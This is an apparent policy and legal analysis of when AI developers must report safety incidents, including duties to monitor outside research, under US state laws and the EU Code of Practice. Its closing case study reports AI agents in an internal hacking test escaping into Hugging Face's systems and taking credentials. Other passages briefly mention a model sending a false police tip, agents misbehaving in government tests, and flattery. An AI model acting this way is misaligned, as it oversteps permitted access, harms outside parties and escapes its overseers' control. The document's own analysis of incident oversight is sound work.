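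## Preprints, blog posts and social media as sources of a company's knowledge

The reporting periods in the California, New York and Illinois laws and the EU's Code of Practice all start when a developer knows certain things, and none of these texts specifies where the knowledge must come from. Preprints, social media threads and phone calls therefore have no special status. Their effect depends on whether the content reached someone whose knowledge counts as the company's, and on how much of the incident it established.

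The states' channels for public reports fit this reading. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) lists what New York's channel must collect. The list matches California's, and neither includes whether the person reporting has published anything. Measure 9.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists research papers alongside police reports, media reports, social media posts and incident databases, without ranking them.

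No statute treats the publication of a preprint as notice to an AI developer of its findings. Property law has such a statute for deeds. Under section 1213 of California's Civil Code, a properly recorded deed gives later buyers constructive notice of its contents, even if they never look it up. Researchers might argue that publishing a paper likewise puts everyone on notice, including the developer, but developers have no single register of findings about AI models to search, as buyers do for deeds.

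Even a famous paper may not contain every fact needed to identify a reportable incident. In *Merck v. Reynolds* (2010), investors accused the drug company Merck of fraud over its painkiller Vioxx. Merck argued that they had sued too late, partly because a published clinical trial had already linked Vioxx to more heart attacks than an older painkiller. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because the investors also had to show that Merck intended to deceive, and the clinical trial gave no evidence of intent. The case concerned a time limit for lawsuits, but its reasoning applies fairly well here. A widely read paper on a model's deception does not reveal a critical safety incident to the developer if it omits a fact that the definition requires and the developer doesn't know that fact from another source.

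### How the forms of publication compare

A publication's form isn't decisive, but it affects how much the publication is likely to contain and who is likely to see it. The table is a rough guide, and individual publications often differ from it.

| Form | Specificity | Ease of checking | Likelihood of reaching the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | High, often with the model version and transcripts | Good if the authors give dates or share logs | High if the title or abstract names the model |
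| Peer-reviewed paper | High, but often about an older model | Good, unless the developer has since deleted its logs | High, though the preprint usually arrives first |
| Institute's blog post | Mixed, often a summary of a longer report | Good if it links to the evidence | High, especially if the institute works with developers |
| Viral thread | Low, often a few screenshots | Poor, unless the poster links to the conversation | Very high, but often through communications staff |
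| Incident-database entry | Low to moderate | Depends on the source it cites | Low, unless someone searches the database |

Peer review matters less here than in science generally. Reviewers assess whether a study's methods support its conclusions, but they rarely have access to the developer's logs, so they usually can't confirm that an incident took place. Review also takes months, so a developer that waited for a journal to accept a paper would miss any reporting deadline that began when its staff read a convincing preprint.

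A social media thread can occasionally be better evidence than a paper. If a user posts a link to the conversation in which a model went wrong, the developer can find it in its records within minutes. The developer may need weeks to identify a conversation described in a paper that omits dates and account details to protect a patient's privacy.

Incident databases are usually the weakest source. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the best-known ones as crowdsourced collections that often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that finds and classifies media reports online. Its entries seldom contain more than the news stories behind them, but a series of entries can reveal a pattern in scattered complaints.

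Several weak sources may also together give a developer enough facts for a reasonable belief, even if none of them would be enough alone. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere. Similarly, a developer might learn the date of an incident from a social media thread, the injury from a local newspaper, and the transcripts from a preprint.

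Authors also revise preprints, and a second version may add a date and model version that the first lacked. EU guidance on medical devices, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), covers a similar case. If a manufacturer reasonably judged a complaint not reportable and later information makes it reportable, the deadline runs from when the manufacturer received that information. In the guidance's example, a complaint arrives on June 1 and the decisive information on July 1, so the report is due on July 16. An AI developer could make the same argument about a revised preprint, provided its first judgement was reasonable and someone at the company read the new version promptly.

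### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

California courts state the imputation rule a little differently from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which the test is whether an employee's knowledge is material to her duties. Ahead of Schedule Law's *What is imputed agent knowledge under California's real estate disclosure rules* (2017) quotes *Trane Co. v. Gilbert* (1968), under which a company is bound by what its agent learns while acting within her authority, on a matter that her authority covers. Under section 2332 of the state's Civil Code, the company also has notice of what the agent should have passed on with ordinary care.

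A safety researcher who reads the paper at work meets all three tests. If she reads it on a Sunday, a strict reading of *Trane* might exclude her knowledge because she wasn't acting for the company at the time. But the paper concerns her job and she ought to mention it on Monday, so a court would probably still impute her knowledge to the company.

The case of the communications employee who sees a post tagging the company is harder to decide. If her job includes forwarding safety complaints to the incident team, what she reads probably counts as the company's knowledge that day. If she only handles press enquiries, the argument for that is weaker. She may also not understand the post. New York's reasonable-belief test requires her to learn the facts, even if she doesn't see that they point to an incident, and she would learn very little from a screenshot of a log she can't interpret.

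An employee who co-authored the paper knows its contents before anyone outside the project does. If she and her university colleagues confirmed the incident in January and posted the paper in March, the reporting period probably began in January. The Restatement has an exception for an employee who owes someone else a duty not to tell her employer, which might apply if a hospital had given her records in confidence. A company would be unwise to rely on this exception if it approved the collaboration and expected to learn the results.

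Companies sometimes argue that a disloyal employee's knowledge should not be treated as theirs. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes the exception for knowledge that an agent acquires through conduct "entirely adverse" to the company. The exception could cover an engineer who secretly sells the model's weights to a competitor, but it could not cover a manager who conceals a damaging paper to protect a product launch, because she is acting at least partly for the company's benefit.

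An automated monitoring tool is not an employee or agent of the company. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so if a tool flags a paper and nobody opens the alert, there is no knowledge to impute. The alert is still evidence that the company could easily have found out. But the commentary dates from 2006, and an AI agent that reads the paper, compares it with the company's logs and drafts a finding does far more than a keyword filter. A court may be reluctant to accept that a developer knew nothing until a person opened the draft.

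### Contractors and scattered knowledge

Some companies pay contractors to receive reports. Under the EU medical-device guidance, a contractor that handles complaints counts as part of the manufacturer, so the manufacturer is aware as soon as the contractor's staff receive the information. According to Kemp's *Updated MDCG 2023-3 Q&A on vigilance terms and concepts*, a 2025 revision made only editorial changes, and none of those listed concern this rule. Under EU data-protection guidance, by contrast, an organisation that has another company process its data becomes aware of a breach only when that company reports it. The Code of Practice does not settle which approach applies to AI developers.

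In California, whether a contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's depends on what the contractor does. Ahead of Schedule Law notes that a professional who only advises a client, without dealing with outsiders on its behalf, is not its agent for this purpose. A bug-bounty platform that accepts researchers' reports for a developer is therefore probably an agent, but a consultant who writes the developer a weekly summary of new papers probably is not. In the consultant's case, the developer would learn of a paper only when someone there read the summary.

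Knowledge can also be split among employees who never speak to each other. One may have read the preprint, while another has noticed an unexplained gap in the monitoring logs. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) also concerned a failure to report, in that case large cash withdrawals, and a federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. But in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a fraud case, another appeals court refused to combine employees' innocent knowledge to find that the company had a guilty state of mind.

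New York's wording makes it easier to treat the combined knowledge of several people as the company's, because a company can plausibly "learn facts" through more than one person. California requires the company to have "discovered" an incident, which is harder to argue when nobody there has connected the facts.

### Wilful blindness

A developer that deliberately avoids learning about a problem may still be treated as knowing about it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a Hong Kong manufacturer copied a competitor's deep fryer, choosing a model sold outside the United States that carried no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check its own design for patent problems without telling him it was a copy. The US Supreme Court treated the manufacturer as knowing about the patent. Under the Court's test, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming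 it. The Court rejected a looser test that required only deliberately ignoring a known risk.

Suppose researchers email a manager to say that the company's model has injured someone, and attach the logs. She believes them and tells her team not to open the attachment until after a product launch. Her conduct meets both parts of the test, but an overworked team's failure to read the email would meet neither.

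A general instruction not to read outside safety research falls between these cases. The instruction is deliberate, but whoever gives it may have no particular incident in mind, so it is hard to show that they believed one had probably happened. Such a policy might breach other duties, but under *Global-Tech* alone it would probably not count as knowledge of every incident described in a paper. *Global-Tech* was decided under federal patent law, so a state court could adopt a stricter or looser version.

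### When researchers tell the developer first

Researchers often tell a developer about a finding before they publish it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reveal text memorised in training. They told OpenAI on August 30, waited 90 days and published on November 28. The finding was not a critical safety incident. If it had been one under a law like California's, and OpenAI had confirmed it on August 30, the report would have been due on September 14, about eleven weeks before the paper came out.

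Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a signatory can delay publication by outside evaluators for 30 business days, and this period also starts before the public knows anything. The Code allows a longer delay only where exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the systemic risk.

A signatory can be made aware of findings without becoming aware of a model's involvement in an incident, because most findings describe no incident. But if the evaluators send clear evidence of one, the periods for reporting the incident and for delaying publication can start on the same day. For example, if they email logs showing a serious injury on Monday, March 1, 2027, and a member of the signatory's safety team reads them at once, the signatory's report to the AI Office is due on March 16, but the signatory can delay publication until April 12, or slightly later if there are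 public holidays.

Measure 3.5 does not suspend the reporting deadline for a signatory that has promised to keep a finding quiet. Reporting the finding to the AI Office does not make it public, because the Office must treat the information as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. The American states exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

The law is less clear when the email arrives and nobody reads it. In agency law, a company generally has notice of a message once it reaches someone with authority to receive it, whether or not that person reads it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which both California and New York have adopted, a company has notice of a message by the time it would have reached the right person if the company had exercised due diligence, which includes having reasonable internal routines. But these rules define *notice*, whereas California requires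 discovery and New York requires the developer to learn facts. An unread email to an address the developer advertises makes a strong case for constructive knowledge, far stronger than an unread thread does, but it probably isn't actual knowledge.

Disclosure may also become more systematic. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed that researchers use a standard form to report flaws in AI systems, that developers run disclosure programmes with legal protection for good-faith research, and that a shared centre pass reports on to every company affected. A form with the model version and the time of the event would make a claim quicker to check, so it would be harder for a developer to argue that it needed weeks before it could believe the report.

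A shared centre could inform several developers of a flaw on the same day, because the same flaw often affects models from different companies. Informing them would not usually set several reporting deadlines running. Wei and Heim explain that a flaw is a condition of a system that can lead to an incident, whereas an incident is an event. A report that a certain prompt defeats five companies' safeguards describes a flaw in five models, and only a company whose model was involved in an incident would have an incident to report.

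### Notice through a regulator

If researchers report an incident only to the state office in California or New York, the developer's reporting period may not begin, because neither office has to tell the developer. The developer could not obtain the report through a public records request either, because both states exempt all incident reports submitted to these offices, whoever wrote them.

Both offices will also publish annual summaries of the incidents they review, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The summaries must be anonymised and aggregated, so a developer is unlikely to learn from them that its own model was involved.

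A regulator could contact the developer on its own initiative. The developer would then know what the official told it, which might be only a stranger's unverified allegation. The call would still be a much stronger reason than an anonymous post to check the logs that day, and it would create a record of when the company heard.

EU medical-device rules cover this more fully. The Medical Device Coordination Group lists national authorities among the sources that may alert a manufacturer to an incident. If the manufacturer investigates and concludes that the event was not reportable, it can file a final report explaining why. Neither the states nor the Code has a comparable procedure, so an AI developer that reaches the same conclusion should at least keep a record of its reasons.

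In the EU, Article 90 of the AI Act lets the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must name the provider's point of contact and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It can also include information the panel gathered itself, which might come from published research. The alert goes to the AI Office, not the provider, so the provider learns nothing from it until the Office passes on the substance, for example in a request for information under Article 91.

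If an alert describes a risk but not an incident, no report is due. The alert can still matter under the Code, because when signatories identify a model's risks, they must take account of relevant information that the AI Office or the panel sends them or releases publicly.

### A worked timeline

Suppose a paper documents a serious injury caused by loss of control of a deployed frontier model. The authors post it on day 0. A safety researcher at the developer reads it on day 3, engineers confirm the incident from the company's logs on day 10, and the company's lawyers classify it as a critical safety incident on day 20. The injury falls under the loss-of-control category in the state laws and counts as serious harm to a person's health in the EU.

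The table does not count the day each period starts, which is the usual rule in California and the EU. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour periods run by the hour, so if the researcher finished the paper at 4 p.m. on day 3, they would end at 4 p.m. on day 6. The table does not adjust for weekends and holidays, which can extend some deadlines.

| Regime | Reading | Clock starts | Last filing day |
|---|---|---|---|
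| California | Facts | Day 10 | Day 25 |
| California | Conclusion | Day 20 | Day 35 |
| California | Constructive knowledge, from inquiry notice | Day 3 | Day 18 |
| California | Constructive knowledge, from when a reasonable investigation would have confirmed the incident | Day 10 at the latest | Day 25 at the latest |
| New York and Illinois | Reasonable belief, if the paper is sufficient | Day 3 | Day 6 |
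| New York and Illinois | Reasonable belief, if the logs are needed | Day 10 | Day 13 |
| New York | Determination by the engineers | Day 10 | Day 13 |
| New York | Determination by the lawyers, if the developer may choose its trigger | Day 20 | Day 23 |
| EU Code | First employee to receive the information, as for medical devices | Day 3 | Day 18 |
| EU Code | Reasonable certainty, if the paper's evidence is clear | Day 3 | Day 18 |
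| EU Code | Reasonable certainty, after a prompt check of the logs | Day 10 | Day 25 |
| Article 55, without the Code | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | No fixed day |

The most likely deadlines are day 25 in California and day 6 in New York and Illinois. A paper can satisfy the reasonable-belief trigger more easily here than in a deception case, because the loss-of-control category doesn't require evidence about the developer's monitoring or increased catastrophic risk. If the paper identifies the model and gives good evidence of the injury and the loss of control, the developer has probably learned enough on day 3 to form a reasonable belief. By the time the engineers finish on day 10, the report is four days late in New York and Illinois.

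Under the Code, the deadline is probably day 25 if the engineers really needed seven days. If the logs were easy to find and a prompt check would have taken two days, the reporting period more likely started on day 5, making the report due on day 20. The same adjustment applies under the constructive-knowledge reading of California's law if the period starts when a reasonable investigation would have found the answer.

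New facts can bring a deadline forward. If the engineers also find on day 10 that the model is still running and could injure someone else at any moment, California, New York and Illinois would require a warning to an appropriate authority within 24 hours, by day 11. If instead the injured person dies on day 12 and the signatory hears that day, the Code's 10-day limit for a death replaces the 15-day one. Taken literally, the 10 days run from when the signatory became aware of its model's involvement, so the report is due on day 20. Under the medical-device guidance, they would run from the news of the death, so the report would be due on day 22.

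All of these dates assume that the developer first heard of the incident from the published paper. If the authors had sent it the paper privately 30 business days before publication, and the developer had read it that day and then worked at the same pace, every date in the table that depends on the developer's knowledge would be 45 days earlier. The New York report would have been due 39 days before the paper was published. Even under the most lenient reading of California's deadline, the report would have been due ten days before publication.

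## Whether developers must monitor outside research

A developer can have a duty to report incidents it knows about without a duty to look for others. The difference matters when a paper describes a real incident and nobody at the developer has read it. The developer has probably done nothing wrong if it only has to report what it knows, but if it also has to look, it may already be in breach because it had no system for finding the paper.

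The EU's Code of Practice contains both a duty to look for reportable incidents and a duty to report them. The laws in California, New York and Illinois expressly contain only the duty to report, although a large developer can take on a duty to look by promising to do so in its published safety framework.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Measure 9.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits signatories to "review other sources of information" to identify serious incidents. Its examples include police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

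Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after a model's release, is looser than Measure 9.1. It lists eleven possible methods, including watching places such as public forums and social media "for patterns of use". Signatories must consider the list but can decide that a method doesn't suit their model. Measure 9.1 refers to this list and separately commits signatories to reviewing other sources. A signatory could therefore have good reasons not to monitor public forums under Measure 3.5 but would still have to review outside sources under Measure 9.1.

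Because Measure 9.1 lists research papers after the words "such as", a signatory could argue that they are only an example, and that reading news and police reports is enough. The Code's glossary says that a list following the word "including" is a minimum, but it has no similar rule for "such as". The argument is weak for developers of the most capable models, since much of what outsiders learn about these models appears only in papers.

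The verb "review" is also weaker than the wording of Measure 3.1, under which signatories "search for and gather" general information about risks, for example through web searches and literature reviews, so a signatory might argue that it only has to review the papers that happen to reach it. But Commitment 9, which contains Measure 9.1, is about keeping track of incidents, and a company can't do that by waiting for people to contact it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, treats monitoring external sources such as research papers as a requirement in its AI Safety Index, which compares developers' safety practices.

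### How often and how widely a signatory must look

The Code sets no interval for these reviews and names no databases. Commitment 9 requires "appropriate" processes, a term the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Under the Code's recitals, the degree of scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. A company whose agents operate computers at thousands of businesses should therefore look harder than one whose model has few users.

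The Code's reporting deadlines give some idea of how often a developer should search for new research. A signatory has as little as two days to report an incident once it becomes aware of its model's involvement. If it searched for papers once a quarter, it might meet every deadline, yet the authorities could learn about a blackout three months after a paper had explained it. For a widely used model, a daily automated search with someone assigned to read the results seems reasonable. EU guidance on drug safety is more specific, requiring companies to search the medical literature at least once a week.

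It is harder to say how widely a signatory should search. A search for the model's name would miss a paper that refers only to "a commercial chatbot", or that names a customer's product but not the model inside it. A search only in English might miss a death linked to a chatbot if it was first reported in a local Portuguese newspaper. A signatory can't be expected to read everything, but it often knows which major products use its model, and it could search for their names too, in the main languages of its users.

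The Code is also unclear about when a signatory can stop looking. Monitoring under Measure 3.5 ends when the developer stops making the model available, whereas Commitment 9 covers "the entire model lifecycle", which the Code doesn't define. This matters for models with downloadable weights, because people may still be running copies years after the developer withdraws the model. The purpose of Commitment 9 suggests that the developer should keep tracking incidents while many people still use those copies.

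Signatories must keep the relevant information they gather about incidents for at least five years under Measure 9.4. Under Measure 10.1, they must also keep records of their risk-assessment processes and key decisions that they can show the AI Office on request. A signatory that kept no record of its searches would therefore find it difficult to prove that it had made any.

### What follows if a signatory misses a paper

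Suppose the doctors in the earlier example post their paper about a patient's death on March 1, 2027, but nobody at the signatory reads it until June 1. Engineers find the conversation in the company's logs on June 4. On the best reading of "aware", the 10-day period for reporting a death starts on June 4, so the report is due on June 14. The Commission could still object that the signatory broke its monitoring commitment, or go further and treat the signatory as having been aware since March.

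The monitoring commitment requires a working process, and no process finds every paper. A signatory that searches daily has probably kept its commitment even if it misses a paper that names neither the model nor the product. A signatory that never searches has broken the commitment, even if there was nothing to find.

The argument for treating the signatory as aware since March is that it would otherwise benefit from its own breach. By not searching, it got a deadline three months later than a more careful competitor would have had. The principle that a provision should have practical effect supports removing that advantage.

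However, the Code treats monitoring and awareness separately. Recital (j) says that information about an incident may be lost "by the time Signatories become aware", which is why they need tracking processes beforehand. Measure 7.6, on updating Model Reports, similarly describes a signatory becoming aware of grounds for an update through its continuous risk assessment. In both passages, a signatory becomes aware by finding information, and neither passage treats it as aware just because it should have looked. Treating signatories as aware on that basis would also create some impossible deadlines. If a paper revealed a model's role in a blackout, the report would be overdue two days after publication, even if a reasonable search would have taken a week to find the paper.

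The better view is that a signatory breaks its monitoring commitment if it doesn't look at outside research, but its deadline for reporting an incident doesn't start to run until it actually becomes aware of the incident. The table applies this view to variations on the example.

| What happened between March and June | Monitoring commitment | When the 10 days start |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable daily search missed the paper | Probably kept | June 4, after a prompt check |
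| The signatory made no searches | Broken | Probably June 4, though the Commission could argue for March |
| An automated search flagged the paper, but nobody opened the alert | Probably broken | Probably June 4, though the alert is evidence against the signatory |
| A safety researcher read the paper in March and did nothing | Probably broken, because a review should lead to some action | In March, when a short investigation would have found the conversation |

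Article 55 itself requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, so the Commission could seek a fine for poor tracking without proving that any report was late. A provider that has not signed the Code could reply that Article 55 doesn't mention outside sources and that monitoring its own logs is enough. The Commission would probably point to Measure 9.1 as evidence of what adequate tracking involves.

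### The state laws and the promises in a framework

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to read outside research, and Illinois's law appears not to either. California does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but that duty doesn't extend to outside research.

A large developer can still have an indirect duty to monitor outside research, because SB 53 requires it to comply with its own framework, as a California Assembly committee analysis notes. The framework must explain how the developer identifies incidents, but the developer chooses the method and might rely on its own logs and an email address for complaints.

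The wording of the promise therefore matters. Suppose a large developer states in its framework that its safety team reviews new research on its models every week, and the team skips all of April. The developer has failed to comply with its framework and could face a penalty, even if none of April's papers described an incident. If the developer had written only that the team "may take external research into account", the Attorney General would have almost nothing to enforce.

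This gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible. That incentive is somewhat limited because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain why, so outsiders would see that it had dropped a promise. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must also review and update their frameworks every year.

A developer may also accidentally create an obligation for itself under California law. If it publishes one framework for both Europe and California, and that framework describes the reviews it carries out under Measure 9.1, California's Attorney General could hold the developer to that description, even though the Code is voluntary.

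New York's act also requires large developers to follow a published framework, and DIGIT could try to add a monitoring duty by regulation. In both states, breaking a promise in the framework to monitor outside research would not alone start the deadline for reporting an incident. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's starts when it learns the facts of one.

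### What companies have promised

The Future of Life Institute looked for frameworks on serious-incident reporting in late 2025 and found no public information about any at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The practices it did find at the first three companies, all of which are covered by the Code, mostly concern what a company does once it has found a problem itself:

- Anthropic publishes reports on people who misuse its Claude models and how it detects them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contained a commitment to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level.
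- OpenAI told the institute that it has formal incident response plans, with thresholds for escalating a problem and staff on call. It can also withdraw a model update worldwide, as it did when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 describes an aim to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

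None of these is a promise to track outside findings. An outside paper might lead OpenAI to use its response plans, but those plans don't commit the company to looking for such papers.

The institute's findings are limited evidence of what the companies do now. It made its assessment before SB 53's framework requirement took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic rewrote its policy the following month. The Code also requires a signatory's framework to describe its processes only at a high level, and requires signatories to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A company could therefore check new papers daily without telling the public. If its published framework doesn't mention the practice, California can't penalise the company for stopping.

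Companies may also hear about outside findings from each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. If OpenAI read a paper about a flaw in several companies' models, it might tell the others. The Future of Life Institute says the details of how the agreement works are unclear. Sharing information about a flaw is also different from searching for incidents.

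### The case for a general monitoring duty

The case for requiring every frontier developer to monitor outside research rests on three claims. If the reporting deadline starts only when a developer actually knows of an incident, developers have a reason not to look. Outsiders also find incidents that developers miss, and searching for their findings takes little effort. All three claims are at least partly true, but each faces a serious objection.

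#### Whether actual knowledge rewards not looking

A developer that ignores outside papers to postpone its reporting deadline also loses free information about faults in its product, so most developers have commercial reasons to read at least some of them. The incentive to ignore a paper is strongest when the paper is damaging but obscure, because the developer gains little from reading it and nobody else is likely to bring it up.

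Lawmakers could remove the reward for not looking by treating developers as knowing whatever a competent search would have found. But developers could not be sure which papers a court would later decide they should have found and believed, so filing an unnecessary report would often seem safer than risking a penalty. The state might then receive a report on every credible paper and struggle to pick out the few that mattered.

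Those reports might also be less candid. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a frank account of what engineers knew and when is as valuable to a plaintiff suing the company as it is to regulators trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expected to file often would have good reason to put very little in each report.

This is a strong objection to deemed knowledge but a weaker one to a monitoring duty. The law could require developers to search and penalise those that don't, but still start the reporting deadline only when a developer actually knows of an incident. A developer would then gain nothing by filing a report on a paper it didn't believe. GovAI has recommended piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some consequences of reporting early and candidly. A safe harbour would make it less risky for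 a developer to admit that it had learned of an incident from someone else's paper.

#### Whether outsiders find what developers miss

Developers do miss incidents. Hoefer describes how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic didn't detect this until late September and told the police in early October. But a literature search would probably not have found the tip sooner, because the police were unlikely to publish it. Better monitoring of the company's own tests would have been more useful.

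The argument for monitoring outside research is stronger for models with downloadable weights, because the developer has no logs of their use. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for this reason that reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including companies that build on a model. As an example of outsiders finding dangers in such models, they cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The demonstration was not an incident, but if someone released such a worm, the developer of the underlying model might well learn about it from a security researcher's paper.

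One objection is that regulators can read published papers themselves, and researchers can report incidents to them directly. In California, researchers can do this through the portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. ARI, an advocacy group, also predicts in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on media reports and whistleblowers for enforcement, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance.

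But a regulator that reads the paper learns only what the researchers know. The developer can match the incident to its logs, find out whether the model evaded monitoring, and check whether the same thing has happened to other customers. In the preprint example, the state needs those facts to tell whether a critical safety incident occurred. The objection does show that a monitoring duty adds little when a paper is already well known. The duty is most useful for papers that a regulator would overlook or could not assess.

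#### Whether searching is cheap

A developer can easily set up automated searches, and its own models could do much of the first reading. The main incident databases are also small enough for one person to read every new entry. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents across the whole industry in 2025, or about one a day, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports, recorded 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026 and has averaged more than 300 a month.

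Social media is different because there are an enormous number of posts about a popular chatbot, and many are false, exaggerated or too vague to check. Checking claims takes more work than finding them. Help Net Security notes that a model's output can vary with the wording of a request and the earlier conversation, which makes incidents harder to reproduce. If a post has no date or transcript, an engineer could spend days on it and still not know whether the event happened.

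A monitoring duty would therefore have to let developers ignore most of what they find. For example, they might check any claim that identifies the model and describes a serious harm, but keep only a one-line record of a post that does neither. This would be a small expense for the largest developers but a greater burden on smaller frontier developers, so lawmakers might limit the duty to large developers, as SB 53 already does with its framework requirement.

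Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues more generally against adding duties. It praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over rigid technical requirements, which leaves companies room to experiment. A duty to read published research mostly avoids this objection because it would not restrict how anyone builds a model. But a law that listed particular databases or search terms could soon go out of date.

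On balance, the case for a limited monitoring duty seems fairly good. Developers would have to search regularly, check credible claims promptly and keep records, but the reporting deadline would still depend on what they actually knew. This would largely bring the states into line with Measure 9.1. The case for treating developers as if they knew everything that has been published is much weaker.

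### Proposals from 2026

Most of the reform proposals from 2026 would expand what developers report or require them to monitor their own models more closely. The proposals put less emphasis on what outsiders publish.

OpenAI's August proposal to California, which Engadget reported, covers only developers' monitoring of their own models in training and evaluation, so it would not require them to follow outside research. Such monitoring might catch an agent breaking out of a test environment, but it would not help a developer find a doctor's paper about a chatbot that has been on sale for a year.

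GovAI's September brief makes seven recommendations. None is to search the literature, but two would make outside claims easier to check. More reliable attribution of AI agents would help establish whose model was involved, and rules on which data developers must preserve would make the relevant logs more likely to still exist when a paper appears. Another recommendation, mandatory reporting of near misses, would increase the number of papers that describe a reportable event.

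In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say that how to triage this information is one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk. A duty to monitor outside research could help the government get that information, but it would also give officials more reports to triage.

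In October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. According to Hoefer, the practices call for tamper-resistant logs, reconstruction of what agents did and root-cause analysis. Like OpenAI's proposal, they mainly concern what a developer can observe in its own systems.

California has gone furthest towards changing its law. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to expand reportable incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that its recommendations are not binding and need legislation.

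CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports a recommendation to cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. In the preprint example, where engineers confirm the incident on March 10, the report would be due on March 12 instead of March 25. But if the period still ran from discovery, the shorter deadline would not affect a developer that never read the paper. It could even give developers more reason to put off checking a paper, since they would have much less time to prepare a report once they knew the facts.

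The report also recommends that licensed independent organisations test developers' models and practices throughout development and deployment. These organisations could check whether a developer carries out the searches its framework describes, which the Attorney General would find hard to do from outside. That would help only if the developer had committed to searches in its framework.

No amendment to SB 53 appears to have changed the reporting duty or added a monitoring duty by early December 2026. California enacted two related laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes them as creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. On that description, neither law requires developers to monitor outside research. Legislators can introduce new bills from December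 7.

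## How the rules apply to outside reports from 2026

In two of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026, outsiders knew that something had gone wrong before the developer did. Hugging Face found AI agents inside its own systems, and a British government institute caught agents misbehaving during its tests. In a third case, at an Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI learned of an event and told the government concerned after a delay.

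These events probably were not critical safety incidents under the state laws, but they can show when a deadline would have started if they had qualified. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, so the dates given for those states are hypothetical.

### What OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, described how an autonomous system of AI agents broke in and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It named no developer and said it didn't know which model powered the agents, or even whether the model was commercial or a free download.

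The agents were OpenAI's and had broken in between July 11 and July 13, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, shows that the company already had several pieces of information about the break-in when Hugging Face's post appeared.

| Date | What OpenAI knew, by its own account |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
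| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Responders found that an internal software service the agents used had been compromised at administrator level |
| July 17 | OpenAI knew of Hugging Face's post and asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| July 19 | A new alert led responders to unexpected behaviour in the same hacking test, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face |
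| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face and concluded that the two events were probably connected |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly attributed the intrusion to its own models |

OpenAI discovered its connection to the intrusion on July 20, partly by accident. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. So the fact that tied the intrusion to OpenAI came from an outsider, but in a private conversation rather than a publication.

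OpenAI (2026) said in its July 21 statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate for the July 19 alert, but the later technical report shows that OpenAI also relied on Hugging Face's evidence to identify the victim.

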